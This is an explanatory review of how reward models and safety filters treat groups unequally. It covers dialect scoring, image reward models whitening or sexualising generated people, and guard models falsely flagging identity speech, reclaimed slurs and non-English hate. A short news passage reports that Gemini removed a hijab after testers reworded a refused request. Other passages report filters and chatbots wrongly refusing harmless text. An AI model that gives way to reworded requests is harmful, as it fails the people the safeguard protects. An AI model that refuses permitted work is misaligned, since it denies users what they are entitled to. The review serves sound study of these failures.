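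### One score for everybody

A second proposed cause is that developers pool everyone's choices into one score. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and 80% of its members prefer answer b, while 60% of everyone else prefers answer a. A representative panel would choose answer a 56% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2). Best-of-n selection would then always choose answer a over answer b, even for members of the group. Better recruitment can't solve this, because the panel already matches the population.

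A reward model could avoid penalising some groups' language or views by responding to what each user asks for, but current ones do this poorly. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four answers that differed in style, such as formal or casual. Each prompt described a situation that suited only one of the answers. The best model picked the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test compared styles rather than demographic groups, but the results suggest that reward models tend to apply one standard even when the prompt calls for another.

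None of these studies isolates the effect of pooling labels across groups. Researchers could do so by training one reward model on everyone's labels and a separate one on each group's, then comparing how well the models predict each group's choices.

### What a reward model inherits

The best experiment on what causes these biases examines the language model that developers start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships,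 such as "love". The original language models differed in the same way before developers turned them into reward models.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through and never closed. With about 100,000 or more pairs from another dataset, it largely disappeared. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

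This experiment shows that the starting model can influence a reward model's values, but it measured preferences between words, not the treatment of groups. The other studies' evidence on groups is only observational. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that higher-ranked reward models were better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes, but this link disappeared among models from the same family, and the starting model predicted stereotype avoidance better than rank did.

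Li and colleagues provide evidence that preference data matter too. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B both start from versions of the language model Mistral 7B, but their developers used different preference data. RM-Mistral-7B had gaps of 14.9 points by religion and 8.1 by location, compared with 9.9 and 5.1 for Eurus-RM-7B. The data may not explain the whole difference, because the two starting versions of Mistral also differ slightly. Repeating Christian and colleagues' experiment with paired AAL and WME answers, or with PRISM users' ratings, would show how much the base model and the preference data each contribute to unequal treatment.

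### From scores to chosen answers

Most of these studies measure only the reward models' scores, and a biased score changes what users see only if the candidate answers differ in the relevant way. If a chatbot writes 16 answers and all are in WME, a preference for WME doesn't affect which one is chosen. *Rejected Dialects* translated both the prompts and the answers for its accuracy test, but a user may write in AAL and the chatbot may produce several answers in WME. The 4-point drop doesn't show how well a reward model would choose among those answers.

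Results from comparing pairs of answers don't carry over directly to best-of-n selection. The best model in Zhou and Li's test was right about 70% of the time when comparing two answers but 49% when choosing among four. Ghazaryan and Dönmez expect that a reward model that strongly avoids stereotypes would rank relevant answers lower in best-of-n selection, but they didn't test this.

The results may also not apply to the best-known chatbots. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier study by Christian and several of the same co-authors, noted that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model, although Song and colleagues had access to NVIDIA's. The 2025 study also found that reward models with similar training can score the same words quite differently, so a result for one open model is weak evidence about a private one.

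## What do image reward models do to the people in generated pictures?

Adjusting generated pictures to raise a reward model's score can change the people in them. In the main study of this effect, raising scores from the reward model PickScore made pictures of women sexual more often than pictures of men. Raising scores from two others, HPS and ImageReward, turned most non-White people White. Other studies also find that scores depend on the people in a picture, but they differ on which groups score higher. There is much less evidence on what happens when a developer instead picks the highest-scoring of several pictures.

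### The six scoring models

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested six scoring models. The first three in the table are reward models in the strict sense.

| Scoring model | What its score comes from |
|---|---|
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic, a record of which generated pictures the visitors to a web app preferred for their own prompts |
| ImageReward | Annotators who rated generated pictures for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them |
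| HPS | HPDv2, a set of pictures from ten generators that annotators ranked, putting image quality ahead of match with the prompt |
| VQAScore | The probability that a question-answering model says "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt |
| CLIP | Web images with their captions |
| Aesthetic score | People's ratings of single pictures, ignoring the prompt |

The developers of HPS had a language model rewrite their prompts, partly to remove bias. HPS still produced the largest changes of race in the study.

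### Adjusting the noise

An image generator starts from noise, a grid of random numbers, and turns it into a picture that fits the prompt. Different noise gives a different picture. In noise optimisation, the developer leaves the generator unchanged and searches for noise that leads to a higher score. If G is the generator, ε the noise, p the prompt and R the scoring model, the search looks for:

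ε* = the ε that maximises R(G(ε, p), p)

The program generates a picture, scores it, and calculates the gradient, which is how a small change to each number in the noise would alter the score. It then moves every number slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100 rounds on each picture, using three generators that draw a picture in a single step. They tested all the scoring models except VQAScore this way.

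They also needed a control, because any change to the noise alters the picture. Their control score is not learned from data and only measures how much fine detail a picture contains, using a calculation that JPEG compression relies on. According to the main paper, this score rewards fine detail, but the formula in the supplement penalises it. Either way, the score contains no information about people, although the amount of detail could still vary with hair or clothing.

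### Sexual images of women

The first experiment used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", covering two genders, six racial groups and 35 objects or activities. A classifier sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual content, and the researchers flagged everything above the lowest level.

Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The largest increase, with the generator PixArt-α, was 25 points. In the published examples, optimisation removes people's clothes or puts them in sexual poses that the prompt didn't ask for. Optimising for ImageReward or the aesthetic score produced a similar gap between women and men with one of the three generators.

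The classifier might flag women's bodies more readily than men's, so the researchers also measured bare skin below the face as a share of the visible person. With PickScore, that share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. More skin isn't necessarily sexual, but the two measures have different weaknesses and their results agree.

According to an abstract on the conference website, the effect was strongest for darker-skinned women. The published paper no longer includes that claim, and it breaks down its results by gender but not by race.

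PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, may be the cause. An earlier study by several of the same researchers found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, so some of the app's users evidently made sexual images with it. If they tended to choose the most explicit picture, PickScore could have learned that preference and applied it to ordinary prompts. Nobody has tested this by retraining PickScore without the sexual images.

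### Changes of race and gender

The second experiment used prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Images generated from such prompts tend to show the same kinds of people, so the researchers first searched for noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor. They then optimised the noise and classified the person's apparent race and gender before and after.

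The paper's charts cover 1,800 starting pictures. The classifier labelled 1,114 of them (62%) as White. The last two columns below come from the charts' counts and percentages.

| Score being raised | Non-White people who became White | White share of all pictures afterwards | Women who became men |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89% | 95% | 16% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 90% | 39% |
| CLIP | 36% | 67% | 26% |
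| PickScore | 21% | 54% | 11% |
| Aesthetic score | 20% | 44% | 8% |
| Control | 20% | 61% | 9% |

The first column of percentages weights the Asian, Black and Latino groups equally. The control turned 20% of non-White people White, probably because disturbing carefully chosen noise lets the generator return to the kinds of people it usually draws. HPS and ImageReward turned a far larger share White.

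Optimising for PickScore or the aesthetic score reduced the White share of the pictures, because PickScore changed 16% of White people to Black and the aesthetic score changed 18% of White people to Asian. The paper's finding that optimisation makes people White therefore applies only to HPS, ImageReward and, more weakly, CLIP.

The researchers also ran the search in reverse, changing the noise to lower each score. If the generator's habits explained the results, people should have become White whether the score was raised or lowered. With HPS, the share of non-White people who became White fell from 89% when the score was raised to 25% when it was lowered, while the share of White people who became Black rose from 0.2% to 16%. This is good evidence that the direction of the change comes from the scoring model.

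The sizes of the changes are harder to compare because the method's default settings weight each score differently and the scores have different scales. A larger change may partly reflect stronger optimization for that score.

### Scores for matched pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues then ran a counterfactual test, scoring matched synthetic images from three collections without changing them. They paired the pictures with prompts naming occupations or traits, such as "A photo of a trustworthy person", and fitted this equation for each prompt:

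score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error

β₂ is the gender gap, and β₃ shows whether that gap differs by race. Scores are in standard deviations. This experiment left out the aesthetic score, which does not depend on the prompt.

On average, 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named occupations. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that US employment figures show are mostly held by men, and women's faces for jobs mostly held by women. The gaps were smaller in a collection whose pictures showed uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these gave other evidence of the person's job.

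A scoring model could pick up this pattern just from the pictures that usually accompany the word "nurse". The pattern can still do harm, because a developer who always keeps the highest-scoring picture could make a job done mostly by women look like one done only by women. Employment figures also can't explain the whole result, since the models gave men higher scores for many jobs mostly done by women but didn't favour women in the same way for jobs mostly done by men.

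The researchers also ranked the racial groups within each matched set. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people first and Asian people last, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". CLIP generally ranked Black people last. VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones.

Some developers now judge generated pictures with models that can answer questions about them. *MJ-Bench*, a test of image judges, found that such models gave more accurate feedback on safety and bias than small scorers based on CLIP. But the VQAScore result shows that such a judge can still link a race with bad qualities.

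These rankings only roughly fit the optimisation results for HPS and ImageReward. If the rankings fully explained the changes, lowering the HPS score should mainly have turned White people Asian, but it turned 12% of them Asian and 16% Black. Ranks also don't show the size of a gap, since a group that leads by a hundredth of a point in every set ranks the same as one that leads by a whole point.

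### Problems with the measurements

The researchers labelled race by using CLIP, one of the models they were auditing, to compare each generated person with photographs from the Chicago Face Database. Hong and colleagues had labelled faces from the web in much the same way. The researchers also used a version of CLIP to find the starting noise. HPS and PickScore are built on CLIP, so optimisation might change something in a picture that CLIP associates with White people, such as the lighting, even though a human viewer would see the same person.

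A shared basis in CLIP is unlikely to explain the whole effect. PickScore is also based on CLIP but turned no more people White than the control did, while ImageReward, which has a different architecture, turned 76% of people White.

The labels are probably still noisy. The researchers aimed for equal numbers from the four groups, or 450 each. They got 461 Black people, but only 147 Asian and 78 Latino people. Either the search often failed or the classifier mislabelled many of the people the search found. Asking human viewers to label a few hundred pictures before and after optimisation would show how much the noise matters.

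Another weakness of the matched pictures, which Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge, is that pictures in a set can also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair or background. The people may also differ in attractiveness, which strongly affects these scores. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 100 celebrity photographs along 40 attributes, such as "young" and "wearing lipstick". "Attractive" was the attribute most strongly correlated with scores from PickScore and two versions of HPS (0.52 to 0.68). Its correlation with ImageReward scores was only 0.30.

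The preference for attractive faces seems to start with people. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank faces presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even among the real photographs. The effect was larger when the instructions mentioned "aesthetic preference" than when they mentioned "image fidelity/quality". ImageReward's annotators received the second kind of instructions, which may explain its weaker preference for attractive faces. But ImageReward also turned most non-White people White, so instructions about fidelity evidently don't prevent a racial skew.

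If a generator draws one group's faces as more conventionally attractive, part of a racial or gender gap could come from the reward model's preference for attractive faces. The gap could still be harmful, because ideas of attractiveness can themselves favour some groups. A developer would then have to address the preference for attractive faces as well as race and gender.

### Do other studies find the same effects?

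Mannering and colleagues also used noise optimisation, with HPSv2.1, a newer release of HPS. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", they raised the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale, as measured by a separate model. Among 300 faces, 61 men became women and three women became men. Most faces whose apparent age changed became younger. Every face was White before and after, so this experiment provides no evidence about race.

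In another experiment, they fine-tuned a face generator to raise its PickScore, then classified the faces with a model that wasn't based on the Chicago photographs or the CLIP comparison. Non-White faces often became White, whereas in Abdel Magid and colleagues' test, PickScore had no more effect than the control. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because fine-tuning changes the generator itself and this generator had learned from photographs of celebrities. They show that a reward model's effect on the race of people in generated pictures depends on how a developer uses it.

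*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, following bias from people's preferences through reward models to finished videos. It starts with pairs in which people had chosen between a picture of a man and one of a woman. In HPDv2, people more often preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities, while in Pick-a-Pic they more often preferred the woman for 11 of 18. These patterns are weak, since coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

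The researchers then scored generated pictures of men and women doing the same activities, and used each reward model to tune a video generator. The video prompts named an ethnicity but no gender.

| Reward model | Men's average lead in score, in standard deviations | Men's share of people in the tuned generator's videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
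| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

Two releases of the same reward model, HPS, pushed the generator in opposite directions, so an audit of HPS is incomplete without the release number. A small average preference for women also came with a large change in the videos. In this case, the change made the videos more balanced because the original generator produced so many men.

The best evidence that preference data can cause such changes comes from a further experiment by Cai and colleagues. They built two datasets from 2.94 million pairs of pictures. Each pair had one picture of a man and one of a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. In one dataset the man's picture was always labeled as preferred, and in the other the woman's was. They trained a reward model on each dataset and used each model to tune the video generator. Men made up 98% of the people in one tuned generator's videos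 and 65% in the other's.

The results for race disagree with those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. When the prompt didn't mention ethnicity, both releases of HPS gave White people below-average scores. Tuning also had little effect on how often White people appeared. They appeared in 374 of 420 videos before tuning, 364 after tuning with HPSv2.0, 390 with HPSv2.1 and 371 with PickScore. These counts come from converting the paper's published measure, which is hard to compare across generators because its baseline depends on how many ethnic groups appeared at all.

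The generator already drew White people 89% of the time, which left little room for an increase. The pictures that Cai and colleagues scored were also less closely matched, so differences in background or clothing could have hidden a preference for White faces. Even so, the claim that HPS favours White people depends mainly on one study's pictures and prompts.

### Picking the best picture

Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that any system using these reward models applies a demographically skewed filter, whether it selects outputs, tunes a generator or chooses training data. Their experiments tested only noise optimisation and scoring, so their conclusion about filters is an inference.

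The optimisation results, including the figures of 89% and 19 points, are weak evidence of what best-of-n selection would do. Noise optimisation follows the gradient for 100 rounds and can reach pictures that the generator would almost never produce by chance. Best-of-n selection can only choose among the pictures that the generator happens to produce, so PickScore can't select a sexual picture if none of the candidates is sexual.

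The scoring results are more relevant because, if the candidates include people of several races and the reward model consistently scores one race higher, selection will favour that race. The size of the effect depends on how large the score gap is compared with the gaps caused by other differences between candidates, such as sharpness and composition. It is therefore reasonable to infer the direction of the effect when a reward model's preference is consistent, but its size is unknown.

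In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) tested selection directly, but only for skin tone. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in 54 generated faces and 210 real photographs without changing the rest of the picture. Xu then simulated best-of-four selection and compared the skin tone of the selected pictures with that of randomly chosen ones. The table gives the difference in degrees on a standard scale of skin lightness. Negative numbers mean selection favoured darker skin.

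| Scoring model | Generated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | −26.1 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| HPS | −14.3 | +4.3 |
| PickScore | −5.2 | −3.2 |
| ImageReward | −0.2 (not significant) | −1.3 (not significant) |

A difference of 26 degrees is about one step on the six-step scale that dermatologists use for skin types. Xu attributes the large effects on generated faces mainly to differences in how the generator renders light and dark skin, and argues that only tests on real faces can reveal a true demographic preference. On the real faces, the aesthetic score and PickScore mostly penalised any change to the original photograph. Shifting the brightness of the background lowered both scores about as much as shifting the brightness of the skin.

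That argument is sound for a filter that selects real photographs for training. But best-of-n selection chooses among generated pictures, so a rendering flaw that lowers one group's scores will affect which people users see. Most of these reward models were also trained only on generated pictures, as Mannering and colleagues point out, so real photographs are unlike their training data.

Changing the lightness of someone's skin doesn't change their apparent race, so Xu doesn't present these results as a refutation of Abdel Magid and colleagues. But selection with HPS favoured darker skin among the generated faces, which suggests that skin lightness alone can't explain why HPS ranked White people first. A more direct test would generate many pictures from neutral prompts, use each reward model to select the best of 16, and compare the people in the selected pictures with those in all the candidates.

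These results are even weaker evidence about training-data filters, because the matched pictures were synthetic and had short, artificial prompts, while a training filter scores real photographs with whatever captions their websites supplied. The audit of LAION's aesthetic predictor is better evidence about those filters because it examined real web images. Abdel Magid and colleagues also didn't test whether a reward model used as a safety filter on finished pictures blocks harmless pictures of some groups more often than others.

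## Whose speech do safety filters block by mistake, and whom do they fail to protect?

Safety filters flag harmless text about some groups more often than other harmless text, and the evidence is most consistent for non-Christian religions. They also miss more hate speech in some languages, including Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters. Most of these findings are about toxicity classifiers and guard models, and two are about chatbots' own refusals. None is about a reward model in the strict sense.

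### How a written policy becomes a verdict

Unlike a toxicity classifier, a guard model applies a policy written in ordinary language, which its developers put in its prompt or build into its training. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, reads a text and a policy and predicts whether the text violates the policy. It assigns raw scores to "Yes" and "No" as possible next words, and the sigmoid formula from preference models converts the difference between the scores into the probability of a violation. If the score for "Yes" is 1 point higher, the probability is 73%, and a filter with a 50% threshold would block the text.

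*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) explains that other guard models give different kinds of verdict. Like Llama Guard 4, Llama Guard 3 gives a verdict and a violation code. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category, such as hate or harassment. WildGuard, from the research institute AI2, answers three yes-or-no questions but gives no category, so a user can't tell which part of its policy a text broke.

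Short safety policies leave some cases unresolved. For example, ShieldGemma's hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, so a Black writer's affectionate use of a slur seems to fall under both rules. How the model classifies it then depends on its training.

The categories a safety filter uses can matter as much as how accurately it applies them. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three moderation systems on 258 counselling transcripts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of cases, OpenAI's service 2% and ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from a category the other two lack, "Specialized Advice", which covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Llama Guard still caught only 34% of the therapist responses the researchers labelled harmful.

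Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline texts, and the developer who installs it also chooses whether to block them. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports that blocking them raised the share of harmful texts the model caught from 47% to 84%, but lowered the share of its flags that were correct from 89% to 69%.

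### Identity words and dialect

Researchers found unequal mistakes in toxicity classifiers well before guard models existed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon and colleagues (2018) showed that a classifier can mistake a word naming a group for a sign of abuse if the word appears unusually often in abusive training comments. Suppose 10% of all training comments are abusive, but 60% of those containing "gay" are. A classifier that relies on single words will raise the score of any comment containing "gay", including "I'm gay". Dixon and colleagues proposed measuring this bias with counterfactual tests on synthetic sentences.

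Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar problem with dialect. Features of African American Language (AAL) were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets, and models trained on those datasets reproduced the correlation. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, summarise the study as finding that the models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in AAL offensive. The same was true of tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, so the finding doesn't depend only on how the study identified the dialect.

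Sap and colleagues also told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that part of the bias came from the people labelling the data. In a later study by Sap and other colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would therefore wrongly block more of what Black people write and miss more of the abuse aimed at them.

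### Five moderation services and nine groups

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested whether newer filters still make such mistakes. They audited Google's Perspective and cloud moderation services, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude, prompted to moderate content. The audit covered text *about* nine groups: women, men, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people.

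The audit used about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and 24,000 other texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers chose summaries because writers increasingly use AI for stories. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode had an age rating of PG-13, TV-14 or lower. They then calculated how much more often a filter flags harmless text about a group:

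suppression ratio = false positive rate for text about the group / false positive rate for all text

A ratio of 1 means the filter wrongly flags text about the group as often as it wrongly flags text overall. Perspective and Google's cloud service return scores instead of verdicts, so for them the researchers divided the median score of harmless text about the group by the overall median. The table shows the group with the highest ratio in each case.

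| Service | What the ratio compares | Short texts | Film and TV summaries and other longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Median scores | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| Google Cloud | Median scores | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| OpenAI | False positive rates | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | False positive rates | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude | False positive rates | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

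A high ratio can come with a low error rate. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of the longer texts overall, so its ratio of 5.05 for men means it wrongly flagged roughly 15% of those about men. Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of the longer texts about men and 8% overall. The paper gives Claude an overall false positive rate of 60% for short texts, but this can't be right if the ratio for white people is 1.97, because their rate would then be above 100%.

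The results for men and white people show that the filters don't penalise only marginalised groups. On short texts, the marginalised group in each pair usually had the higher ratio, except for race. Longer texts showed no clear pattern. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that differences in subject matter could explain some of these gaps. If films about men contain more shootings, a filter that flags violence will flag more summaries of those films, even if gender has no effect on its decisions.

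A regression that held text length and the other group labels constant gives clearer evidence about religion. Compared with other text, the odds of a false flag for text about non-Christian religions were about 3 times as high with OpenAI's service, 4 times with Claude and 5 times with Llama Guard. Claude and Llama Guard were less likely to falsely flag text about Christianity than other text, while OpenAI's service was slightly more likely to.

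The reason for a flag also depended on the group. Filters tended to flag text about disability for self-harm, text about both gay and straight people for sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions for hate. The abstract also mentions violence for non-Christian religions, but the comparison in the paper covers hate. Text about disability was often flagged for self-harm, but Llama Guard and OpenAI's service had about 15% lower odds of wrongly flagging it overall, with other factors held constant.

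Google's results should be interpreted differently because its categories include "Religion & Belief" and "Health", which describe topics rather than harms. The researchers used each text's highest score in any category, so a harmless summary of a film about Islam could count as suppressed because the service had correctly recognised its subject. This would affect users only if a developer chose to block texts on religion.

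The template test is the strongest evidence that identity words themselves cause false flags, because it puts different words into the same short phrases. Perspective's ratio was 3.6 for LGBT terms and 2.9 for disability terms. OpenAI had trained its service on similar templates, and its ratio was at or near zero for seven of the nine groups. The ratio was still 3.6 for LGBT terms and 1.8 for heterosexual terms. Training can evidently remove some of these associations, at least for sentences like those in the training data.

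Some of the "mistakes" on ordinary comments are debatable. The researchers read 50 comments that the datasets labelled harmless but OpenAI's service flagged. They judged that 23 contained biased speech against a group and that 42 were political. Someone who considers biased speech harmful would say that the filter was right to flag many of these comments. The audit used 2024 versions of the services, so its figures may not describe the current ones.

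### Reclaimed slurs

People sometimes use a slur for their own group to express affection or pride. A filter that reacts to the word will block this speech along with the abuse. In tests from 2021 that Sabadin and colleagues describe, four hate speech detectors correctly classified only 18% to 40% of these harmless uses. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, so their difficulty was with slurs rather than strong language in general.

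Chance and Chang tested newer models on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: one against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. They compared four moderation systems (OpenAI's service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four older general-purpose language models and Perspective, which is now closing. Members of the targeted communities had already judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory.

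The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the models agreed with the annotators' majority judgement, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The models' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. If a model and the annotators each called 60% of posts reclaimed, they would agree on 52% by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed on about 66%. On the whole, systems built for moderation did no better than general-purpose models.

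WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as a harmful request. Its developers designed it for messages to a chatbot, however, not social media posts. Llama Guard 3 flagged many reclaimed uses as hate. Its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics", and an affectionate use does neither.

All the models did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where nearly every kappa was negative and the highest was 0.04. However, the annotators' labels are a weak standard for judging the models. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected them for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* from only 21 annotators, recruited through groups for AI researchers. On a scale similar to kappa, the annotators' agreement on whether a use was reclaimed was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.10 for the slur against gay men and −0.03 for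 the slur against Black people. If annotators agree no more than chance would predict, the majority label is largely noise, and even an excellent model could have a kappa near zero.

A second result depends less on agreement about particular posts. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would want a post reported if its author belonged to the community, and if the author did not. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the slur against Black people, the gap between the two averaged 0.42 when annotators assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. Perspective gave every post containing that slur at least 0.40, in effect scoring Black users as if they were outsiders using the word against Black people.

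### Explaining reclamation to the model

Because a guard model can read a policy, a developer can try to fix this problem by explaining reclaimed language in the prompt. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory uses, results improved for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation service, but worsened for Llama 3 and WildChat, the other two general-purpose models. They couldn't steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard this way because the form of those models' output is fixed.

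Even the improvements didn't show that the models understood the posts better. When the researchers told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy, its average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the slur against Black people, the falls were 0.15 and 0.13, so the statement worked almost like a higher threshold for flagging posts. Results improved because about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses and the model had been flagging too many of them, but the change would also let more real abuse through.

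The models' explanations for their verdicts changed more than the verdicts did. When the prompt included the definitions, the explanations repeated words from it, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and referred less to features of the post itself, such as emojis or playful language.

The gains are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, the longer prompt told models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the annotators had, while the shorter prompt didn't, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction alone. Second, Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service didn't follow instructions outside its fixed categories, so the gain reported for that service needs confirmation.

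### Who gets less protection

Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in eleven languages, using test sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it, and the hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows results for four of the languages and two guard models, PolyGuard and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

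| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| French | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models missed far more hate in Hindi than in any of the other ten languages, but Hindi also had the lowest false positive rate. An audit that counted only false positives would therefore make Hindi speakers appear to be the best treated. Meta's own figures for Llama Guard 4 showed the same trade-off outside English.

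Using a larger model helped little in Arabic and not at all in Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each model gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing would get 50%. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average in nine languages from 65% to 81%, but Arabic rose only from 55% to 59% and Hindi stayed at 54%. The sentences could be classified, since individual native speakers reached a balanced accuracy of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

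The study also concludes that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers both by blocking harmless speech and by missing hate, but only the missed hate is well established. The differences between languages in PolyGuard's false positive rate were no larger than chance would produce, once the researchers allowed for many sentences sharing a template. All the false positive rates are much higher than they would be on everyday text, because the harmless sentences were chosen to be difficult. The paper argues that filters should look at behaviour instead of words, but the experiment didn't test this, and the three researchers have an interest in the argument because they run or advise a company that develops harm detection systems.

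Chatbots can also protect groups unequally through their own refusals, without a separate guard model. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2026) found that models refused to write harmful content about some groups more often than others, with differences by gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion. If a chatbot refuses to insult one religion but agrees to insult another, followers of the second are less protected. Chehbouni and colleagues had found unequal refusals of *harmless* requests, where the group with more refusals is worse off. So a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing what users asked for.

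Sometimes the safety policy itself doesn't cover a harm. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (October 2026) described tests by the Guardian on AI-generated portraits. ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab on request but refused to remove a dress. Gemini refused at first but produced a picture without the hijab after the testers reworded the request. Claude replied that it couldn't edit images and wouldn't remove a hijab even if it could.

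ChatGPT said that removing a dress exposes the body, while removing a hijab changes a head covering, but it acknowledged that exposing a woman's hair could violate her privacy or religious practice. A filter that looks only for nudity could make no errors and still allow a hijab to be removed. The tests used simulated women, and the report doesn't say how many attempts were made, so they show that such edits were possible but not how often the chatbots allow them. A chatbot's explanation of its decision also isn't reliable evidence of the rule its filter applied.

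### Why a low error rate can block so much

Most messages to a typical chatbot are harmless, so even a filter with a low false positive rate can block more harmless messages than harmful ones. For example, if a filter checks 10,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, and catches 90 of the harmful ones, it makes more wrong blocks than right ones if it blocks more than 0.9% of the harmless messages.

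| False positive rate | Harmful texts blocked | Harmless texts blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 10% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

If the filter blocks 5% of one group's harmless texts and 10% of another's, someone who sends 20 harmless messages would have one blocked on average in the first group and two in the second.

This effect often doesn't show up in test sets because so much of their text is harmful. If half the texts were harmful, the same filter, with its 5% false positive rate, would block 9,000 harmful texts for every 500 harmless ones, so about 95% of its blocks would be correct.

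### Which mistake matters more

Harsh and colleagues argue that missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content, so they ranked 14 guard models by the share of harmful texts they caught. The test used 79,331 English texts, of which 55% counted as harmful. Qwen3Guard caught the most, at 84%. They criticise models such as Llama Guard 4, which caught 33%, as dangerously conservative.

The benchmark's published figures also imply a false positive rate for each model. The next table applies both rates to the earlier mix of 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless texts.

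| Guard model | Harmful texts blocked | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion parameters) | 84 | 4,600 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 77 | 3,120 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33 | 1,100 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25 | 720 |

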